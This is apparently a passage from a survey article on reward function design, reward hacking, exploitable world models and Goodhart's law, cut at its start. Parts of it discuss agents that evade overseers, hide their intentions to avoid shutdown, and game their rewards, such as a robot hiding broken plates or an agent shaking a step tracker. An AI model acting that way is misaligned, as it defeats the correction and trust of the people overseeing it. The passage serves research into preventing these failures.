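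Byrnes doesn't think that setting traps, or honeypots, would fix this. A prisoner who has been caught escaping several times still wants to get out, and will leave if a riot opens the gates. Similarly, a caught agent may learn to recognise traps without losing its interest in real opportunities to break the rules. The comparison assumes that the agent already wants something the rules forbid. An agent that had never gained from breaking a rule might instead learn to dislike breaking rules, so the result depends heavily on how early and reliably the overseers catch violations.

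A stronger objection is that the overseers could improve along with the agent. Developers could begin with a system that doesn't scheme and use each trustworthy assistant to supervise the training of the next. Byrnes accepted this counterargument as valid in the discussion of the same essay and revised the passage, though he rejects the approach for other reasons. He also concedes that his claim of a smooth path from small evasions to serious scheming is not decisive.

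Critics also point out that developers routinely train chatbots on human feedback without producing AIs that try to seize power. Byrnes replies that today's chatbots owe most of their abilities to imitating human text, and that training on feedback changes them only a little. He expects the danger to come from systems that get their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning, and notes that language models trained on automatically checked answers already lie and cheat at times. This lying and cheating supports the second and third steps. The fifth is still a prediction about systems that don't yet exist, and Byrnes says the basic argument isn't conclusive, because training doesn't always find the strategy with the highest reward.

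### Designing the reward function

People sometimes do the right thing when nobody could find out, which suggests that their built-in rewards are not purely behaviourist. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes tries to explain this behaviour by imagining an all-powerful being that offers him a cup of bubble tea for his spouse if he lets it destroy a planet of happy aliens he will never meet. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant.

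He hypothesizes that part of the human reward system learns from real people and then applies what it learned to thoughts. When someone sees or hears another person, a detector in the brain learns what people and their feelings are like. When nobody is present, the detector stops learning but keeps working, so imagined suffering still produces a negative reward. If it kept learning, it would find that harming absent people has no unpleasant consequences, and compassion for them would fade.

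The robot could have a similar detector for broken plates, trained only while the plates are in plain view. If the robot later considered pushing the pieces under the sofa, the detector would respond to the broken plates it imagined, even though no camera would show them. The designer would have to find where the learned model represents plates, which is difficult. Training must also stop at the right time. If it stops too early, the detector may not identify plates correctly, and if it never stops, the detector will learn not to respond to hidden damage.

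A reward based on the agent's thoughts can also miss some of them. An agent might learn to think about damage in terms that the detector doesn't recognise, much as people avoid thinking about suffering that upsets them. The argument against behaviourist rewards therefore also applies when the detector is imperfect. Byrnes treats his proposal as a research direction and says he has no complete solution.

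Some people argue that this account gives too much weight to the learned value function, because a person's most impressive long-range choices come from explicit forecasts. Someone deciding between two research projects may ask which would do more to prevent a disaster and pick that one, without a gut feeling for either. The learned values might only make careful thinking feel worthwhile, while the person chooses the goal by reasoning.

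The reply is that forecasting an outcome can't make it matter to the agent. Someone could define "my utility" as the share of the world's shirts that have an odd number of buttons, forecast it accurately and plan how to raise it, yet have no wish to do so. Preventing a disaster matters to them because it connects with things they already value, such as friendship or the good opinion of people they admire. This explains why a goal needs some source of value, but the critics still have a point about precision. An agent that cares about "preventing disaster" has to work out what counts as a disaster, and its rewards may not distinguish disasters from other outcomes.

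A related objection is that no single number, given as a reward as events happen, could specify what people want from a very capable agent. Two agents might receive identical rewards throughout training, yet one might conclude that only living humans matter and the other that any conscious software matters too. Extra rewards would help with cases that people can recognise and evaluate. In other cases, the designer depends on how the agent extends its values, which is the same problem as goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun.

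### The Era of Experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, are more optimistic about rewards. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own long-running interaction with the world, using world models to predict the results of their actions.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" objects to rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. As with MONA, an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. The paper favors "grounded" rewards, which measure results. For example, people who have eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which gives an assistant more information than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

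No single measurement covers everything a user might want, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that chooses and combines them. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps, then learn from the user's satisfaction how to combine them better. The agent optimises these measurements while the network optimises the user's feedback, so a little human input could guide a lot of learning. Silver and Sutton also suggest that continuous interaction could make agents safer by letting them notice unintended consequences and adjust, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

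Byrnes thinks this fails for any measurements the network might combine. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for user satisfaction could force the user to report being satisfied. If every available reward function leads a powerful agent to do something harmful, choosing among them cleverly doesn't help. Programmers usually respond to bad behaviour by switching the agent off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work until agents can foresee it and hide their intentions.

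The two sides agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Silver said in an interview that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes agrees that such agents could become very capable. They disagree about whether feedback will still correct an agent that can influence it. Rewarding measured results makes correction harder in one respect, because an agent that acts in the world has more ways to affect a measurement than one whose proposals an expert rates in advance.

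### Reward as evidence about a hidden quantity

De Font-Reaulx suggests that these debates combine two jobs that reward does in the textbooks, updating the agent's estimates and defining what the agent is trying to get. He argues that in living creatures, different things do these jobs. A reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, just as the image on the retina is evidence about distance. People use the retinal image to judge distance without trying to obtain any particular image.

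He presents this as a middle way between two older views. In the first, reward is the signal from food, sex or pain, which would make science and love only means to more of that signal, and the best life one spent pressing a button. The second defines reward as the achievement of a person's considered goals, but it can't explain how they learned those goals. Treating the signal as evidence leaves room for reflection, so someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories can want it less without tasting it.

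In the mathematical version, an unknown parameter $\theta$ fixes the basic value $u_\theta$, and the agent observes a signal $o$ at each step. Ordinary temporal-difference learning still finds the right values in a small environment if the signal is correct on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s,a,s'\,] = u_\theta(s,a,s').$$

The errors in the robot's sensor cancel out over many evenings if it randomly reports 1 point too many or too few, but not if it always counts hidden pieces as intact plates. De Font-Reaulx's own example of such a failure is a creature whose basic value is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar.

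The proposal changes nothing for a simple critic, which learns the average signal whether the designer calls it the reward or evidence of something else. It matters only for an agent that has other information about $\theta$ and a model of how the signal can go wrong. De Font-Reaulx says that such an agent, if rational, would not wirehead, because wireheading would produce misleading evidence about its own target. Everitt and Hutter's chess example shows that calling rewards evidence is not enough, since their agent still chose to rig its sensor until they restricted its actions.

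A commenter on *Reward Function Design* raised the same distinction. Byrnes replied that he uses the term "reward function" for whatever code fills that place in the algorithm, and he asked for an algorithm that treats reward only as evidence. The commenter knew of no standard one, but thought some Bayesian methods could be adapted, and pointed to the similar ideas behind assistance games. The commenter also thought that an agent unsure whether its signal is accurate would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions, because later evidence might show that it had been wrong about what was valuable.

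## Errors in the reward and errors in the model

A planner can choose a bad plan even when its reward is correct. Suppose the table-clearing robot has the household's full formula, with −30 for lost plates, but its world model puts the risk of breaking a stack at 1% instead of 20%. The model might have trained only on recordings of people carrying plates singly, for which 1% is correct. Carrying the plates in a stack then scores 10 − 1 − 0.01 × 30 = 8.7 and beats carrying them singly, at 6.7, although the stack's true score is 3. Raising the penalty for lost plates wouldn't help, because the model gives both plans the same risk.

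The prediction does not have to be exact. The robot carries the plates one at a time as long as its model's estimate of the stack's risk is above about 7.7%, so an estimate of 10%, half the true figure, would not change its choice.

### Two ways to reverse a ranking

In the example, the world model's error reverses the ranking of two plans, as a missing plate term in the formula can. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of such a reversal for rewards. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$. Two reward functions $R$ and $R'$ are *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

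$$J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R'}(\pi') > J_{R'}(\pi).$$

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition models, $T$ and $T'$, which give the probabilities of each next state. They are *exploitable* if

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

Both definitions depend only on whether the set contains a reversal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition for rewards canonical but "particularly strict", since a single reversed pair is enough.

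Some incomplete rewards pass this test. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never reverses a ranking, but one that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning it above cleaning both other rooms, which the owner values more. In this example, a designer can safely leave rooms out only if they are worth no more in total than any single room the proxy includes.

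Any reversal that a wrong model causes could also come from a wrong reward. If the robot knew the true risks but the designer had set the plate penalty at 1.5, the stack would again score 8.7 and win. But a wrong reward can cause some reversals that a wrong model cannot. For example, an agent might earn points only for pressing a red button, which it can press in every state. A wrong reward that favours a blue button can change the ranking of its policies, but no error about where its actions lead can.

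### Why large sets of policies always contain reversals

Skalse and colleagues prove that, with two exceptions, reversals are unavoidable when the set of policies contains some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. The exceptions are when the two reward functions rank all the policies identically, and when one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy in the set the same return.

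The plates show why. With a penalty of 15 instead of 30, the robot ranks its three plans correctly:

| Plan | True score (penalty 30) | Proxy score (penalty 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry them singly | 6.7 | 6.85 |
| Carry them in a stack | 3 | 6 |
| Bin them | −20.5 | −5.5 |
| Carry singly, with a 10% chance of binning | 3.98 | 5.6 |

In the last row, the robot draws lots to choose a plan and then follows it. This gamble is better than the stack under the true reward but worse under the proxy. Under the true reward, the stack is worth as much as a gamble with a 13.6% chance of binning, while under the proxy the figure is 6.9%. Any gamble with a chance of binning between those figures produces a reversal. To rule out reversals, each policy would have to be worth as much as the same gamble under both reward functions, which would then rank everything the same way.

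This argument needs an agent that can make one random choice and stick to it, but the theorem also covers policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the best or are almost deterministic does not avoid the problem.

For policies of this kind, the proof for rewards depends on the return being linear in the reward. If $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted, then

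$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

Changing the reward doesn't change the counts $F^\pi$, so averaging two reward functions averages their returns. Changing the transition model does change the counts, so averaging two models generally doesn't average their returns. Suppose a robot earns 1 point a minute until it drops its stack. It earns 5 points on average if the risk of a drop is 20% a minute, and 100 points if the risk is 1%. At the average risk, 10.5%, it earns about 9.5 points, far below 52.5, the average of 5 and 100. Transition probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1, so they can't be negated or rescaled in a proof as rewards can.

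*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore uses a different proof, based on small changes to a policy. In each model, some direction of change raises the return fastest. If the two models' directions differ, some small change raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, which gives a reversal. If the directions agree throughout a region of policies, the models must rank all policies alike. The return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in one region extends to the rest. The same proof covers transition models and rewards, and gives matching results for both.

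### Choosing from a short list

Reward errors are easier to limit when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, such as the three plans without the gamble. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function then has a non-trivial proxy that ranks the policies differently but never reverses a pair. The designer can find one by changing the reward gradually until two policies first tie. Lowering the plate penalty from 30 to about 10.5, for example, makes carrying the plates singly tie with carrying the stack, and the bin still comes last. This proxy never ranks a worse plan above a better one, but it gives the robot no reason to prefer careful carrying to the stack.

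*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that this theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line, which is an easy condition to meet. With that correction, the guarantee holds for rewards, but the same conditions do not guarantee this for transition models.

The counterexample has two rooms, each with one correct action worth 1 point. The agent starts in either room with equal probability and can follow one of three policies. Whichever way its actions move it between the rooms, always acting correctly earns the most, acting correctly in only one room earns an intermediate amount, and never acting correctly earns nothing. All transition models therefore rank the policies the same way, so no model gives a different ranking that is free of reversals.

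Every wrong model in the counterexample is harmless, so the result is less worrying than it sounds. It rules out a general guarantee like the one for rewards, but it does not show that an agent with few options will exploit its model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does not establish which conditions would give a guarantee for finite sets, and suggests that simple ones are unlikely to exist.

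### A safe planning horizon

Most designers would accept small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines a weaker condition, under which a reversal counts only if the two policies' scores differ by more than $\varepsilon$ points under each model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The error $\delta$ is the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action. If an action has only two possible outcomes, this distance is the difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to either outcome, which is 0.19 for the stack.

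With a discount factor $\gamma$, an agent has an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ can occur if this horizon is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. An error of $\delta = 0.01$ gives a horizon of 11 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91, while the stack's error of 0.19 gives only about 3.3 steps. Doubling a long horizon requires cutting the error to about a quarter.

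A simple case shows where the limit of 11 comes from. An agent earns 1 point per step until it falls into a state with no rewards. In one model, the left action carries a 1% risk of this at every step and the right action carries none. The other model reverses these risks. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, the safe action in each model is worth 11 points and the risky one is worth 10. The models therefore disagree by exactly 1 point about the value of each action, and they would disagree by more at any longer horizon.

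Current agents plan well beyond such limits. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing that no reversal exceeds 1 point would require an error below about 0.001%. Even if the designer accepted reversals of 33 points, a tenth of the highest possible return, the error would have to stay below about 0.03%. This limit applies to every state and action, because $\delta$ is the worst error anywhere in the model, so a model that is perfect except for one rare action can still exceed it.

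An agent that fails the test may still be safe. In two exploitable examples with a discount factor of 0.9, the formula allowed for reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52 points, but the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. The pair of models with the larger error had the smaller reversal.

### How often planners find reversals

The theorems show that reversals exist, but they don't show how common or large the reversals are, or whether a planner will find one. For example, the plate penalty of 15 is hackable once the robot can gamble, yet the robot still picks the right plan.

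Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition also counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which an agent is unlikely to discover. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple behaviour of this kind could still matter if it came early in training, because people might come to trust the proxy before further optimisation made the true reward fall. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice by taking some care. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking the policy before deployment.

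*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) gives direct evidence that planners find reversals in world models. Tian, Wen and Li carried out the plan that a planner held after each round of its search, for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Depending on the combination, the final plan failed on between 0% and 68% of the problems that a plan from some round had solved. The share was at least 14% in seven combinations. On all 82 problems where they could compare a failing final plan with an earlier successful one, the world model had rated the failing plan better.

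One of the worst cases came from incorrect position records in the training data. A planner using the world model DINO-WM had to steer an agent through a door between two rooms. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions changed by only one. The model learned to predict both, and its overall prediction error looked normal. The planner then found oversized actions that appeared to reach the goal. After the model was trained on corrected positions, the planner lost 5% of the problems it had already solved, down from 52%.

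### When people judge wrong predictions

An error in the world model can also cause an error in the reward. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, give the example of two imagined clips of an agent in a maze. In one, the agent walks around a wall and reaches the goal in seven steps, and in the other it passes through the wall and gets there in three. Someone asked which clip shows the task done better may choose the faster one. A reward model trained on such answers would then encourage the planner to exploit the flaw in the world model. The reward model could keep favouring routes that lead into the wall even after someone corrects the world model.

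Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking which clip is more realistic, and using the answers to train the world model. They keep the Bradley–Terry model but replace a clip's total reward with the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives it. For clips of a single step, the predicted chance that a person picks the first one is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the world model's probabilities for the two results. Suppose the model gives a 20% chance that the agent stops at a wall and a 60% chance that it passes through. It then predicts that a person will find stopping more realistic only 25% of the time. When the person does choose it, training makes stopping more probable relative to passing through.

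Each label carries little information. Starting from an untrained model, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million labels to match or beat what the model learned from 1,000 real transitions. RENEW makes better use of labels by starting from a trained model and collecting them mostly for states where three versions of the model disagree. On a sliding-tile puzzle, 100,000 labels collected this way cut the prediction error from 1.32 to 0.21, compared with 0.42 when the states were chosen evenly. On Sokoban, labels for evenly chosen states made the model worse, while RENEW improved it.

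In mazes, 1,600 labels were enough for a clear improvement. The table gives the share of transitions that each model predicted correctly.

| Maze size | Before | Evenly chosen questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In these experiments, a program that knew the true next state supplied every label in place of a person. It always chose the closer prediction, so the results are an upper limit on what people's answers might achieve. Evenly chosen questions worked better than RENEW in two control tasks with continuous states when each question compared two candidates. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and disagreement between models, but not whether a planner stopped exploiting the model. A planner could still exploit a maze model that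 is 97% accurate if the model contains even one passage through a wall.

The method targets obvious mistakes, such as objects passing through walls. The stack is a harder case because it could realistically survive or fall, and the robot is wrong about how often each happens. If people always chose the likelier result, the best fit to their choices would push the predicted risk of breakage towards zero, making the error worse.

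### Avoiding uncertain predictions

An older remedy leaves the world model as it is and steers the planner away from predictions that may be wrong. Researchers developed it mainly for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

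where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To estimate $u$, designers often train several networks on the same data, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions differ. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to differ where they have little.

Suppose three networks predict a risk of 1%, 2% and 12% for the stack. The average is 5%, so the stack scores 7.5, more than the 6.7 for careful carrying. The predictions differ by up to 0.11. If $\lambda$ is 10, the stack's score drops by 1.1 to 6.4. All three networks make the same prediction for careful carrying, so its score doesn't change and the robot chooses it.

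*MOPO* (2020) tested uncertainty penalties and found that agents did much better with them. *MOReL* (2020) instead treats an action as unknown if any two networks' predictions differ by more than a set threshold. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when the agent imagines taking an unknown action, the imagined sequence ends in a special state with a large negative reward. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) links uncertainty penalties to a soft form of robust planning, in which the agent allows for a range of possible models instead of trusting one.

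The penalty also makes the agent avoid good plans that it knows little about. Suppose the household buys the tray that cuts the stack's risk to 2%, and the networks estimate the risk at 0%, 0% and 6%. Their average is correct, and the tray scores 8.4. With $\lambda$ at 10, the penalty lowers that score to 7.8 and the robot still uses the tray. If $\lambda$ is 30, the score falls to 6.6 and the robot keeps carrying the plates one at a time. The robot avoids the stack and still uses the tray only when $\lambda$ is between about 7 and 28, and the designer would need to know the true risks to work out that range.

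Researchers disagree about how much this caution limits an agent in new situations. Some argue that pessimism should be as mild as possible. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) proves that, in tasks where the agent has to learn a symmetry, it can be pessimistic to any degree and still generalise as well as possible, provided its pessimism respects the symmetry. For example, a robot that penalises unfamiliar movements equally at two mirror-image counters can still apply what it learned at one to the other. If its recordings lead it to penalise movements at only one counter, it may need mirrored copies of the recordings as extra training data.

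An ensemble also can't detect an error that all its networks share. If the recordings contain no stacks and every network predicts a 1% risk, the networks don't disagree and the robot carries the stack. In the task with the mislabelled positions, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five networks, which raised the planner's success rate from 39% to 61%. With corrected labels and without the penalty, the success rate was 82%.

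Their own remedy reached 76% success without correcting the labels. A small network estimates the total movement that would have led from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match that estimate. This exposed the oversized actions, because the predicted states did not fit them. The check brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost solved problems, and in one of those cases success fell from 67% to 52%.

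## How much search a learned reward can bear

A planner compares many plans and carries out the one with the highest score. If the scores contain random errors, the chosen plan is likely to be overrated, so its score is too high on average. This happens even when the evaluator underrates plans as often as it overrates them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

In Smith and Winkler's example, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are each worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to about 1.5 with 10 options, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. It is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, which still held after Smith and Winkler corrected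 some of their simulated figures in 2007.

Picking an overrated plan does harm when the reward model scores the worse plans less reliably, though it does none if all the plans are equally good. Suppose the table-clearing robot considers ten familiar ways of carrying the plates one at a time, each worth 6.7, and 1,000 unfamiliar ways of stacking them, each worth 3. Its reward model scores the familiar plans with a standard error of 0.5 and the stacking plans with a standard error of 2. On average, the highest score will be about 7.5 among the familiar plans and about 9.5 among the stacking plans, so the robot will nearly always carry a stack.

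Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value one would have expected before seeing it. If true scores $X$ and errors $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, a plan with the estimate $\hat x$ has an expected true score of

$$\mu + (\hat x - \mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average true score for plans of that kind. If the stacks' true scores vary around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a stack with an estimate of 9.5 has an expected true score of 3 + 6.5 × 1/5 = 4.3. The robot then carries the plates singly.

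When the errors are equally large for every plan, the expected true score keeps rising with the estimated score. Searching harder then yields less than the estimated scores indicate, but it doesn't make the result worse on average.

### When search leaves the familiar cases

Searching harder can make the result worse if it leads to plans unlike those the evaluator learned from. This is one form of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

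- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, as in the optimiser's curse.
- Extremal: strong selection leads to cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone acts on the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the measure.

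Suppose the robot's training clips show people carrying plates at up to one metre per second, and viewers preferred the faster clips. The reward model learns that speed is good, which is true within that range. A planner that searches widely will find that throwing the plates is faster still. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It recommends Bayes' rule for the regressional form and calls the extremal form harder to anticipate. The robot could correct its scores for thrown plates only if it already knew that its reward model fails at high speeds.

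The frequency of very large errors also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that optimising a measure can harm the goal when the gap between them has a long tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but common enough to account for most of the highest scores. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the errors are independent of the goal. This more general analysis is necessary for planners, because the evaluator's errors depend on the kind of plan.

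### Overoptimisation curves for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far language models could optimise a learned reward before their answers got worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against the smaller models using best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and reinforcement learning with PPO.

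The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the optimised policy, so that it measures how far optimisation has shifted the choice of answers. The true reward then closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

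where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$ sampling, $d^2 = \log n - (n-1)/n$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, for example, the true reward would peak at about $n = 150$ and fall back to its starting level at about $n = 24$ million.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data. $\beta$ shrank steadily as the reward models grew. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. The formula predicts that training a new reward model on fresh labels in each of $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final reward, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

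These experiments used GPT-3 models and labels that were right by definition, so the experiments leave out the errors people make about what they want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but didn't find a formula for its effect. Still, the shape of the curve seems fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

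### A planner that fails to open a drawer

A planning agent applies this kind of optimisation afresh at every step. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect on simulated robots. Their planner, MPPI, starts from a policy that copies recorded behaviour. It takes the copied policy's plan for the next 20 steps, makes 256 noisy variations and scores them all. It then averages the variations, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carries out the first action of the average. The weight of plan $i$ is proportional to

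$$\exp(\hat J_i/\lambda),$$

where $\hat J_i$ is its learned score and the temperature $\lambda$ sets how hard the planner searches. A plan that scores 1 point more than another gets 1.4 times the weight when $\lambda$ is 3, and about 22,000 times the weight when $\lambda$ is 0.1. Bakshi and Bose call $\lambda = 3$ gentle search and $\lambda = 0.01$ hard search. Hard search comes close to picking the single best-scoring plan.

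In the main experiments, the planner used the exact simulator as its world model, so wrong predictions could not cause a failure. For two tasks with walking robots, crowd workers made 2,000 comparisons each, agreeing with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for the "cheetah" and 64% for the "hopper". In three other tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. Its copied policy came from ten scripted demonstrations. For each of these tasks, a program that made occasional mistakes compared up to 2,000 pairs of clips, agreeing with the true ranking on 86–88% of pairs.

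Bakshi and Bose also compared clips themselves, without knowing the true scores. On 300 pairs from the drawer task, one of them agreed with the true ranking in 97.6% of the cases where they chose a winner. The table shows the true return in the drawer task.

| What controls the arm | True return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy alone | 898 | 10 of 10 runs |
| Plain average of the noisy plans | 852 | 10 of 10 |
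| Hard search, true reward | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| Gentle search, 500 synthetic labels | 707 | 18 of 20 |
| Hard search, 500 synthetic labels | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| Gentle search, 300 human labels | 851 | 20 of 20 |
| Hard search, 300 human labels | 216 | 0 of 20 |

Searching improved on the copied policy when it used the true reward, but did much worse than not searching when it used either learned reward. In recorded runs with the reward learned from synthetic labels, the arm stayed in a corner that the reward model rated highly but that never appeared in the training data. With the reward learned from human labels, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

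The problem remained when the planner used a learned world model. Hard search with the true reward still scored 1,013 on the drawer task. With the reward learned from 500 synthetic labels, gentle search scored 842 and hard search scored 650. With a reward model that judged camera images, the planner opened the drawer in only one of ten hard-search runs.

*Goodhart in the Planner* is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. All its tasks are simulated, its reward models are small, most results are averages of only ten runs, and its two authors provided the human labels. They disclose that they used the language model Claude for the experiment code and the derivations, and checked the output. The gap between 898 and 216 is too large to be due to chance, but it is unknown how often such failures occur on real robots.

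### Why accuracy gave no warning

The reward model trained on human labels agreed with 97% of the held-out comparisons, more than any other model Bakshi and Bose trained. Designers often rely on this kind of test, but it covers only pairs for which the person chose a winner. In 55 of the 300 drawer pairs, the person couldn't tell which clip was better.

To test whether those pairs mattered, Bakshi and Bose relabelled the same clips by their true return. With all 300 pairs in the right order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well after they dropped 55 pairs at random, but never opened the drawer when they dropped the 55 close pairs instead. A planner that chooses among small variations of one plan needs these fine distinctions. For example, a viewer may see little difference between a gripper that closes on the handle and one that closes just short of it and so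 can't open the drawer.

How well the reward model ranked the planner's own proposals was a much better guide than how well it did on labelled data. The model trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its scores for the proposals correlated at only 0.07 with their true scores. The hopper's reward model looked poor on the labelled data, with a per-step correlation of 0.08, but its correlation on the proposals was 0.66.

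Search helped where the reward model could make up for the noise that the planner adds to the copied plan. In the window task, this noise does little damage, and hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392 at every number of labels. More labels made hard search safe on the drawer task, where 2,000 synthetic labels gave a return of 948. More labels were not enough on the plate task, where the return still fell from 977 with gentle search to 319 with hard search. On the cheetah, the return was 412 with the copied policy, 480 with gentle search and 262 with hard search. Hard search hurt the hopper's return even with the true reward, because the hopper often fell over beyond the planner's 20-step horizon.

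### Error spread times distance moved

Bakshi and Bose also prove how much a planner can lose by trusting its scores. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the proposals. An error that affects every proposal equally doesn't count, because it changes no weights. Let $w_i$ be the number of times by which the planner raises the weight of plan $i$ above an equal share, and define the distance moved as

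$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i-1)^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of proposals. If $\hat\Delta$ is the gain that the learned scores predict and $\Delta$ is the true gain, then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sigma_e\, s.$$

No smaller bound holds without further knowledge of the errors, so the largest gain the planner can guarantee is $\hat\Delta - \sigma_e s$. The table shows this calculation for 256 proposals whose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, when the errors have standard deviation 0.5.

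| Plans that share the weight equally | Distance moved | Predicted gain | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 128 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Best 64 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Best 16 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Best 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | −5.2 |

Drawing more proposals makes the last row worse, because the distance moved grows roughly with the square root of $N$ while the best score rises very slowly. If the errors vary as much as the scores, the planner can't guarantee any gain and should weight all proposals equally.

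When a guaranteed gain is possible, the best weight for a plan is proportional to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, and plans below the cut-off get no weight. This is called "chi-squared" weighting, after the distance measure in the bound. The best temperature satisfies $\lambda s = \sigma_e$, a condition the planner can check from its own weights.

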